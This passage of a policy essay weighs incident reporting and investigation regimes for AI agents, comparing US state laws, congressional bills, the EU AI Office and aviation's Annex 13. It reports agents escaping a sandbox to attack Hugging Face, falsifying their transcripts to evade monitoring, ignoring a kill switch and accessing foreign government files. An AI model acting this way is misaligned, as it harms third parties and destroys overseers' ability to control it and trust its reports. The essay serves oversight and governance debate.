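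Models also change much faster than aircraft. An airliner design stays in use for decades, so a finding about one crash can protect passengers for years. Developers can retrain a model within weeks, so a finding about one model may come too late to affect its use. Findings about training methods, sandboxes and the handling of alerts should stay useful for longer, because companies carry these methods and systems over from one model to the next.

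The NTSB also publishes much of its evidence in public files called dockets, which lets outsiders check its reasoning. But according to OECD's *AI Reconstructs and Leaks Protected Cockpit Audio from UPS Crash* (2026), people used AI tools to rebuild protected cockpit recordings from images in one docket, and the NTSB suspended public access to its dockets. An investigator of AI incidents who published transcripts would face a similar risk, since material that looks harmless may reveal more than intended.

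### What American law requires now

No federal law specifically requires developers to report agent incidents, so the existing duties come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

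This law did not require the attack on Hugging Face to be reported, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. KQED explains that the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, still considers it strong but thinks more work is needed. He softened it to overcome industry opposition after the governor vetoed one of his earlier bills.

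KQED's conclusion may be too simple. SB 53 has one reporting trigger that does not depend on injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law exempts tests designed to bring out such deception, but ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, and nobody asked OpenAI's agents to falsify their transcripts. KQED wrote in July, a month before METR and Redwood disclosed the false records. A state lawyer could argue that OpenAI should have reported the false records, though proving a greater catastrophic risk would be difficult.

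New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive the reports. Amendments brought its text close to California's, so it may well leave out similar incidents. Illinois passed its own frontier safety law, SB 315, in 2026, weeks before a broad federal proposal appeared in June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

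Even when an incident qualifies for reporting, a state may learn little, because officials mostly receive a summary. Arnold and Llerena had long worried that reporting requirements were insufficient. A report under SB 53 must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement" describing what happened. The Office of Emergency Services must review the report, but SB 53 gives it no power to enter the company or demand transcripts. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which may persuade a company to file a report but won't make the report more detailed.

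### Proposals in Congress

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced with four other House members on 23 July. The bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. A developer would have to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred.

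The bill would therefore have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have had to report anything earlier, because the bill does not define "loss of control". On 27 June OpenAI's responders saw agents using an improvised message board, and the company could have argued that this was not a loss of control.

The Under Secretary would have to review every report and give Congress anonymised totals once a year. The reports would stay confidential and would contain little more than California's reports do, unless the Under Secretary required additional information by regulation.

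The bill would also require the largest developers to retain a licensed verification organisation that could show its independence from the AI industry. The organisation would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would send its reports to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit them first. These are better terms than METR had at OpenAI, but the organisation's job would be to assess the company's safeguards at least every six months.

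According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination and 90 days on a full written finding. Breaking such an order could cost a company $10 million a day. A suspension would stop the danger temporarily, but the summary lists no one responsible for finding out what caused it.

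The bill has not become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. Democrats then won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The original bill would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, while the new version would override only weaker state laws and would expand incident reporting.

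The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, deals with emergencies. According to Henrys in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model takes a risky action its developer did not intend. Such an order would work only if the company could shut the model down. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI had to pause training after one agent bypassed several safeguards and failed to respond to a kill switch. An investigation might explain such a failure, which a shutdown order would not do.

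Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, have proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards for the secure use of agents, including tamper-proof logs of their actions, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Such logs would make any later investigation more reliable. However, the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, and they concern the deployment of agents, whereas the incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing.

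In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune worked on a bipartisan bill that one news report in September called the only viable option before 2027. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

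None of these measures would create the investigator that Arnold and Llerena want. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reports that Representative Ro Khanna has called for a new federal agency, but as one part of a five-step plan that also includes certifying new models and criminal penalties. The closest effort so far is a new House caucus on AI safety, which plans to assess the causes of incidents informally, through members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community. These contacts may get answers quickly, but a company can ignore them.

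### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's agency

Anthropic's leaked draft bill was a variation on the FRONTIER Act. thezvi thought it was stronger in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objected that it seemed to set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a company's models. Dario Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better.

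Calvin's objection is awkward for Amodei, whose June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had proposed a powerful regulator. TechCentral reports that he wants a federal agency modelled on the FAA, with legal power to block unsafe models. The FAA certifies aircraft before they carry passengers and can ground them afterwards. A similar AI agency would decide whether a company could release a model, so few companies would want to withhold transcripts from it.

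But a regulator is in a poor position to investigate accidents involving products it has approved. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the NTSB criticised assumptions about pilots that the FAA had accepted when it certified the aircraft. If Amodei's agency approved a model that later attacked another company, someone else would need to examine the approval. His proposal is best seen as an addition to Arnold and Llerena's, since aviation has both a regulator and a separate investigator. The agency would also have missed many of the incidents of 2026 if it had reviewed models only before release, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

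### What Painter asked of the Senate

METR's president, Chris Painter, testified on 30 September before the Senate subcommittee led by Josh Hawley, a Republican. Hawley had opened an inquiry three weeks earlier and complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details. He gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions and supply documents, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*.

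In *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, Krishnan (2026) reports that Painter asked the government and the companies to tell the public more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work, and incidents in which agents behaved in unwanted ways. Painter said that agents now act too fast and too often for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

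This request is more modest than Arnold and Llerena's. More disclosure would help other developers learn from an incident, and Congress could require it without creating an agency. But the company would still write its own account, and OpenAI's left out the false transcripts.

Hawley preferred liability, arguing that AI companies should pay for the harm their products cause, as other manufacturers do. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent the next incident, but it is an unreliable way to find out what happened, because lawsuits often end in a private settlement. Several senators backed Painter's call for more public reporting, but the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

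### The case against a national investigator

Critics of a new agency have good reason to worry that it would be slow. The NTSB took more than 17 months to reach its conclusions on the Boeing panel, while METR and Redwood published their report four weeks after their first day at OpenAI. In 17 months a developer might replace a model several times. Anthropic had already replaced Mythos 5 by the time the UK institute published its analysis in October.

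The NTSB partly makes up for the slowness of its investigations by publishing the basic facts of a serious accident, usually within about a month, and it can issue urgent recommendations at any time. An AI agency could do the same, and METR has suggested narrow early investigations because of this delay. The time needed to set up the agency is a bigger problem. If that took as long as it did for the Chemical Safety Board, the first investigator would arrive in 2034.

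Expertise is scarce, and most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Arnold and Llerena would let the agency bring in groups such as METR, and the party system would let it use the developer's own engineers under its direction. The UK institute has shown that a government body can run sophisticated replays, but the institute lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the models. Legal powers could supply that kind of evidence. With them, even a small agency could learn things that a better-staffed evaluator could not, but it would need enough experts to know what to ask for.

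Political control is a more serious danger. In June, according to TechCentral, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of their release. Anthropic had to disable both models worldwide overnight. It restored them two weeks later, after negotiations that it said followed no rules or protocol. The R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that officials could use the same tool against any company that becomes inconvenient.

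An administration could misuse an investigator in a similar way, by sending inspectors to a company it disliked and ignoring incidents at one it favoured. Formal independence may not prevent this. President Trump dismissed a member of the NTSB in May 2025, and his administration proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board.

Arnold and Llerena would reduce the risk by allowing an investigation to open only on clear triggers and limiting it to the incident. If the triggers were also mandatory, as they are for the NTSB in aviation, officials could not quietly skip an investigation to protect a company they favored. It would also be harder to use the investigator against a company if it had no power to block models. The events in June show that the government can already switch off a company's models without an investigator. A public finding about what went wrong might make an arbitrary order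 harder to defend.

The last worry is that companies would search less thoroughly for incidents, or write less down, if what they found could be used against them. Anthropic found its four incidents by searching its own files and disclosed them, and a state has now sued OpenAI, citing the company's own figures. Other developers may conclude that it is safer not to disclose what they find.

Aviation deals with this problem by keeping the NTSB's conclusions out of damages suits and by protecting many people who report their own mistakes. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid an FAA penalty. Congress could offer AI developers similar protection for prompt reports and set heavy penalties for concealment. Arnold and Llerena also suggest legal protection for certain confidential information.

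Nguyen and colleagues are wary of treating companies too gently. They argue that investigating why a model misbehaved helps to build the company's defence, and they want investigators to begin with management's decisions. In their timeline, an OpenAI team first saw a warning on 26 May, and the company found a last copy of the models still running 64 days later, on 29 July. They go too far when they say there is no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable, since agents got around OpenAI's repairs within about a day of the tests resuming. But they are right that the outside investigation at OpenAI excluded most of what managers did.

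A national investigator could examine both. The NTSB's report on the Boeing panel covered the company's training and supervision as well as the missing bolts, and it did not stop anyone from suing Boeing. An investigator of AI incidents could likewise explain why the agents attacked and who decided to resume the tests on 7 July, and leave penalties to prosecutors and courts. It would also need to protect employees who talked to it. Nguyen and colleagues note that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes.

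## The case for inspectors from several countries

An American investigator modelled on the NTSB would answer to the US government, which also promotes the American AI industry and decides which foreigners may use its models. People in Europe, Canada or Australia, whose computers the same agents can reach, would learn only what that government chose to share. Multi-jurisdiction inspection would reduce that dependence by letting inspection bodies under different governments examine a developer's failures, separately or together.

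Inspection by several countries could take three forms. Parallel national inspectors would each use their own country's law against any developer that does business there. This needs no treaty, but each inspector could obtain only what its country's law and bargaining power allow. Joint teams would follow rules that governments had agreed in advance. One country would lead, and others would have a right to join the team and see the evidence. Countries already investigate air crashes this way. A single international body would employ its own inspectors and send them to developers in every member state, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Such a body would be the hardest to create, because the countries where the developers are based would have to let it in.

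### Four premises

The argument depends on four premises: that one government has jurisdiction over most frontier developers, that it has its own stake in their success, that failures cross borders, and that several inspectors are harder to capture or shut down than one. The ministers, legislators and scientists who hold these views mostly use them to argue for other things, such as common standards or a domestic AI industry.

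OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are all American. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because its headquarters are in London, where a British inspector with legal powers could visit it. The Chinese developers answer to the Chinese government, which has at least as strong an interest in their success as the US government has in that of American developers.

British politicians have been the most outspoken about the home government's stake. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, warns in its *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that Britain could lose access to critical technology "at the whim of its partners". She wants Britain to develop more of its own. A stake in an industry doesn't always make a government lenient. American senators and state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and California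 is suing it. But the concern about leniency is about the federal executive, which could pressure a national investigator in a way that California could not.

Foreign governments also have interests at stake. The European Union has reason to be hard on American companies because it wants its own AI industry, but also reason to be lenient because it relies on American technology. Inspectors from several countries would therefore bring several biases, which would hopefully not all favor the same side.

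There is strong evidence that failures cross borders. OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki. In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had accessed files on a government website without permission, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. But a country that an agent has attacked mainly needs a prompt and truthful account of what happened, and it needs its own inspectors only if it cannot rely on someone else for that account.

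The case for inspection depends most on the claim that several inspectors are harder to stop than one, but that claim has the fewest defenders. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, comes close to defending it. In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, he urges the EU to work with middle powers such as Canada on "rules that no power or company can dictate". He is talking about rules, but the same reasoning could apply to inspectors.

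Whether having several inspectors makes an investigation harder to block depends on how independent they are of one another. Suppose a company or its government has a one-in-three chance of blocking any one inspector. If it has to block three inspectors independently, its chance of blocking all of them is only about 4%. If a single order from Washington can block all three, the chance is still one in three, and the extra inspectors don't make blocking any harder.

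Companies also lobby more than one government. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a House of Commons letter to Britain's AI minister, Onwurah complained that Matt Clifford was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. Clifford had also advised the prime minister on AI. Inspectors from several countries are harder to capture only if the same company isn't lobbying all of their governments.

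### How Britain lost its early access and got it back

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK AI Security Institute test it first. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* reported that some British officials suspected, without confirmation, that the US government had asked for this.

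In late September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them, and a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. A senior American official, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, said that the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners received them.

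That is a fair reason when a model is good at finding weaknesses in software. But the same official also justified the request by saying "they're American companies", and said it was the policy for every new frontier model. Yet the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, at about the time Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5.1. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested or the White House had not applied it evenly.

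The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had dropped the request. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced the change the next day. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan had lobbied for the change and partly credited a recent summit with King Charles III, ministers and technology executives. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

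The practical damage was limited. About six weeks passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and the reversal. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* notes that the two companies released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, during that period. By 23 October the institute had published experiments on both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so it had lost only early access to Mythos 5.1. An investigator of past incidents can usually wait a few weeks for access.

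The institute's inquiry into its own July incident also went ahead. Its staff already held the transcripts because they had run the test, so nobody in Washington could block their access.

The episode supports the premise about the home government's stake. The US government cut off a close ally's access through a request with no published legal basis, and at least one of the two companies appears to have complied. The episode gives much less support to the idea that having more institutes makes them harder to exclude. The UK institute was the best-funded public tester in the world, and it was as easy to exclude as everyone else outside the United States. Ten more institutes that relied on the companies' goodwill would not have changed this.

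A British regulator with legal powers might have been harder to exclude. The House of Commons' business committee has asked for one separate from the institute, which it notes depends on voluntary cooperation. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants the regulator to be able to demand independent verification of safety claims and to pause high-risk training and testing. Its list of ten weaknesses in British safeguards includes the lack of legal powers to access models and of mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses. The committee also wants an international convention.

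The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, has since found that he can obtain little without such powers. He asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report on the speed of AI research at the company. Anthropic refused on 4 December, saying the redacted passages could help other developers if they became public. *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), a letter of the same day, asks for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne reasonably argues that a worry about publication doesn't explain why a committee cannot read the report in private.

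### Proposals for international oversight

The proposal closest to multi-jurisdiction inspection is an open letter that about 400 scientists from 34 countries published on 13 October (news reports give between 406 and 463 signatures). Signatories include the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes the letter's three recommendations. The first is that organisations that develop, deploy or test models with hacking skills should at first keep them entirely disconnected from outside networks. The second is that governments and experts should set up an international body to standardise safer ways of giving such models more access, and to record and track containment failures. The third is that developers should have to report these failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

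CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the signatories also want independent oversight, because they think voluntary commitments are not enough. But the three recommendations describe a body that sets standards and keeps a register. None of them would let its staff enter a company, demand transcripts or question employees. The body would know only about incidents that developers reported, and if California's allegations are right, OpenAI kept most of its incidents from the public. A legal duty to report would help, but somebody would still have to check that companies obeyed it.

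One signatory, the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh, compared the proposed body to the way the aviation industry learns from every crash. Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) reports his view that countries can cooperate on reporting without all adopting the same regulations. This is sensible and would make the register easier to create. However, the aviation industry learns from crashes because investigators go to the wreckage, and it would learn much less if they had to rely on reports from the airline and the manufacturer.

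At the G7 summit in June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a different kind of institution, a forum where democratic countries, possibly under American leadership, would agree on standards for advanced models. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* quotes OpenAI's Chris Lehane, who hoped the standards would help these countries keep their access to frontier models. The US government had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models a week earlier, so the offer was appealing. But an American-led forum would leave the home government in charge, which is the problem that multi-jurisdiction inspection is meant to solve.

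Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared Altman's idea to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. The Board coordinates the work of national financial regulators and reviews how well they carry out agreed reforms, but it does not send inspectors into banks. In September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a similar council for technology with other G7 ministers. The council would evaluate models, which goes further than setting standards, but testing a model does not reveal why it carried out a particular attack.

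In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July, 1,171 people who work at frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The statement does not cover incidents or inspection. Any agreement to slow down would need people to check that companies were keeping to it, and those people might also be able to investigate incidents. They would need different skills for that, however, since reading an agent's transcript has little in common with counting the computers in a data centre.

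Governments also have a network of AI institutes. It began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members compare methods and test models together, and in 2025 they ran a joint exercise on agents. The network cannot compel a company to do anything, but it could help joint inspection teams because its members' staff have already worked through disagreements about how to test an agent.

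President Trump has rejected this approach. When the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called in September for a "single set of global principles and standards", Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme". His position may be softening. Rozen, in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, treats the decision on British access as a sign of this and adds that Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. Letting foreign officials read those reports would be a much bigger step.

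### The European AI Office

The European AI Office already has legal power over American developers. The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and a company outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Europe therefore has part of what a system of parallel national inspectors would need.

The Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, Article 91 lets the Office require a developer to hand over documents and other information, and incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to a fine. If the information is not enough, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself. It can appoint independent experts to do this and request access to the model, including its source code. The Office can also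 demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

These powers would have helped METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, where the company chose which transcripts to provide. The European Commission has a right to enter a company's premises in competition cases, but these powers do not give the Office a right to enter a developer's premises. The Office therefore still depends on the developer to find the right records, and it may not notice if some are missing.

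The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets the deadlines for reporting serious incidents under Article 55 of the Act. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

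The reports must also include a root cause analysis covering the inputs the model received, the outputs that led to the harm and any safeguards that failed. This is far more than California requires. The company still writes the analysis, but the Office could use Article 91 to ask for the evidence behind it.

Most of the large developers have signed the Code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. Elon Musk's company signed only the safety chapter and Meta did not sign, though the Act binds both.

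The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that by the end of July OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before the public heard of them. On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. It asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and more than 30 other companies about copyright and training data.

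The Commission took longer to ask about the incidents themselves. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, called together the EU's scientific panel on AI on 9 October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission approached both companies that month. On 6 November the AI Office sent them more specific questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. On 4 December unnamed people told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said that so far it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

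Virkkunen told Reuters on 9 October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. If she is right, Europe doesn't need an international body, only time to apply its law. For incidents of this kind, the Act contains stronger powers than any American law now in force, and three months is too little time to prove her wrong.

But a month later, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission did not have an overall picture (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The companies had sent it reports, but it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. An inspector who cannot find unreported incidents has much the same problem as the scientists' proposed register.

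The Act also may not cover these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal experts doubt the Act applies. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a different view from a Commission official, who said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they take effect once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

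The official's reading is sensible, since an exemption for experiments is unlikely to have been meant to cover break-ins at other companies. The Act's wording gives it less support. The exemption does not cover tests under real-world conditions, but the Act defines those as tests of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended OpenAI's agents to be on the open internet. Bloomberg's sources also mention treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission opens a case, a court may have to decide.

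Other doubts concern the EU's resources and its willingness to use its powers. The AI Office has about 125 staff, which Benifei thinks is nowhere near enough. After the US imposed export controls in June, the EU needed months to test Anthropic's Mythos, and an EU official conceded that the same thing could happen again. The official also admitted that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because it depends on their technology. Shortly before the powers took effect, the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, and Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

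### Who may join an air crash investigation

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that governs international civil aviation, sets out which countries take part in investigating an aircraft accident. The country where the accident happened must investigate and leads the work, though it can hand all or part of it to another country. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and manufactured, and the country of the airline, may each appoint an accredited representative, who can bring technical advisers.

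Accredited representatives can visit the site, examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, see all relevant evidence and attend progress meetings. They must share what they know and may not publish anything from the investigation without the lead country's consent. They receive the draft report and normally have 60 days to comment. If the lead country rejects their comments, they can ask it to attach the comments to the final report.

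Countries whose citizens died or suffered serious injuries have weaker rights. They can send an expert, who may visit the site, receive the facts the lead country has approved for release, and get a copy of the final report. A country that supplies information, facilities or experts at the lead country's request can also appoint an accredited representative.

These rules give a disappointing result when applied to the attack on Hugging Face. They look promising for software that operates across borders because governments wrote them for aircraft that fly between countries.

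| Country with a right under Annex 13 | Closest equivalent for an AI agent | In the attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Where the accident happened (leads) | Where the victim is based | United States |
| Where the aircraft was registered | Where a government has the model on record | None for the research model, which was never released |
| The airline's country | Country of the company running the agents | United States |
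| Where the aircraft was designed and manufactured | Country of the company that trained the model | United States |
| Countries with dead or injured citizens | The same | None |
| Countries that help on request | For example Britain, through its AI Security Institute | Only if the United States asks |

A literal copy of Annex 13 would not have helped Europe in the best-known incident of the year, because the United States would have led the investigation and held every other place in it that a country could claim. No foreign inspector would have had a right to see any transcripts.

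The result would hardly change if the location of the attacked servers determined which country led the investigation. Companies rent computing power in many countries and can move their work within minutes, so a developer or victim could end up choosing the investigator by choosing a data centre. The victim's home country is a more stable criterion.

Governments could add a rule that gives a seat to any country where the developer sells its models. Under that rule, the EU and Britain would have qualified for the Hugging Face investigation. Governments could also give a seat to every country whose computers the agents entered. The Commission is still asking whether the incidents affected organisations in the EU.

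With seats like these, the investigation might have gone roughly as follows. After OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, the United States would have promptly notified the other countries. Their representatives would have seen the same transcripts as the American team and could have asked why nobody was examining the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July. Annex 13 calls for a preliminary report within 30 days, which would have been due around 20 August, a few days before METR and Redwood published theirs. The final report would follow within a year if possible. If the Americans had left out the false transcripts, the Europeans could have insisted on attaching a dissent.

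All this requires a US body to lead the investigation, and the United States does not have one. Annex 13 coordinates existing national investigators, so a country that wants joint teams first needs its own national inspector.

Some of the other incidents of 2026 fit the rule better. Australia would have led the inquiry into the access to its government website, with an American representative for OpenAI's side. In the UK institute's July incident, Britain ran the agents and an American company had trained Mythos 5, but the inquiry would have been led by the country of the software maintainer who was attacked. Instead, the UK institute investigated its own test, which it had set up wrongly. It seems to have been candid about its mistakes, but an outside lead investigator would have been better placed to judge them.

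One weakness of Annex 13 is that the country leading the investigation may have caused the accident. In January 2020 Iran's armed forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, and Iran led the investigation. Canada, which lost 55 citizens, had only the limited rights Annex 13 gives to countries whose citizens died, and it found the Iranian report badly inadequate. But after a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, Ukraine handed the investigation to the Netherlands, which had lost the most citizens. Annex 13 allowed both arrangements, and under similar rules for AI incidents, a government with a stake in its AI companies could either lead the investigation itself or hand it to another country.

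### Duplication, disagreement and forum shopping

Several inspectors would ask a company many of the same questions. OpenAI already faced this in the autumn, when it had to deal with the Senate, California and Brussels at once. Answering the same questions repeatedly would leave a company's safety staff less time to fix the problem. The inspectors would also compete for the few people who understand frontier models.

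Joint teams would reduce this burden, because one team could collect the evidence and the others could work from copies. Repeating the analysis is often worthwhile. The UK institute and Anthropic reached the same view of Mythos 5 from separate replays, which makes that view more credible than if Anthropic alone had reached it.

Inspectors who repeat each other's work will sometimes disagree, and a company could then quote whichever report suited it. Aviation investigators have had such disagreements for decades. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in 2019, Ethiopian investigators blamed the aircraft's flight control software in their final report. The NTSB agreed that the software was a cause but thought the report included too little about the crew. Ethiopia did not attach the NTSB's full comments, so the NTSB published them itself. Both sides had seen the same flight data, so outsiders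 could at least work out what they disagreed about, though some might suspect the American agency of defending an American manufacturer. When two reports are based on different evidence, as OpenAI's and METR's accounts of the false transcripts were, readers can't tell who is right.

Forum shopping is a greater concern with parallel inspectors. A developer could settle early with the mildest one and then tell the others that the matter was closed. It could move its riskiest tests to a country with no inspector, or keep new models out of countries with a strict one. Anthropic at first gave Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, even with no inspection expected. A rule like Annex 13's helps because the facts of the incident determine who leads the investigation, but it works only if the developer cannot easily change those facts. This is another reason to choose the lead by the victim's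 home country rather than by the location of a server.

### If the home government refuses

The most serious obstacle is that the United States could refuse to join an agreement on joint teams, or join and then ignore it. Even Annex 13 lets a country give notice that it will depart from parts of the rules. The US government could also stop a company from cooperating abroad, presumably with export controls like those it imposed on Anthropic's models in June.

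Parallel inspectors partly address this, because they do not need American consent. A developer that wants European customers has to deal with the AI Office, and a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover is a strong reason to answer its inquiries. But if American law forbade the company to answer, it would have to break American or European law, or leave one of the two markets. European officials already worry about provoking Washington, so they would probably not push a company that far over an incident that injured nobody.

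An inspector in a victim's country could still collect the victim's own records without asking the developer or the US government. Hugging Face, for example, reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. But without evidence from inside the developer, the investigation would be partial at best.

The United States also has reasons to agree. American companies want to sell to foreign governments and businesses, which may become reluctant to buy if agents keep breaking into other people's systems and only Americans are allowed to find out why. An agreement would also let American inspectors join the investigation when a foreign developer's agents attacked an American company. Washington changed its mind about Britain within a few weeks, which suggests that it can be persuaded to reverse a refusal, but also that it may withdraw permission it has given.

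### China

An agreement would have drawbacks whether or not it included China. Altman's forum would be for democratic countries, which would exclude China. Yet Moonshot AI has had an incident of its own, and agents trained in China can reach foreign computers as easily as agents trained in California. An agreement without China would also place extra scrutiny on American developers and none on their main competitors, and American companies would surely use that as an argument against it.

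People who argue for including China usually want to slow AI down. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, criticises Dario Amodei for saying little about international coordination. It argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the two countries would probably have to slow down together. An agreement to slow down would require far more trust than one on incidents, so governments might find it useful to start with incidents.

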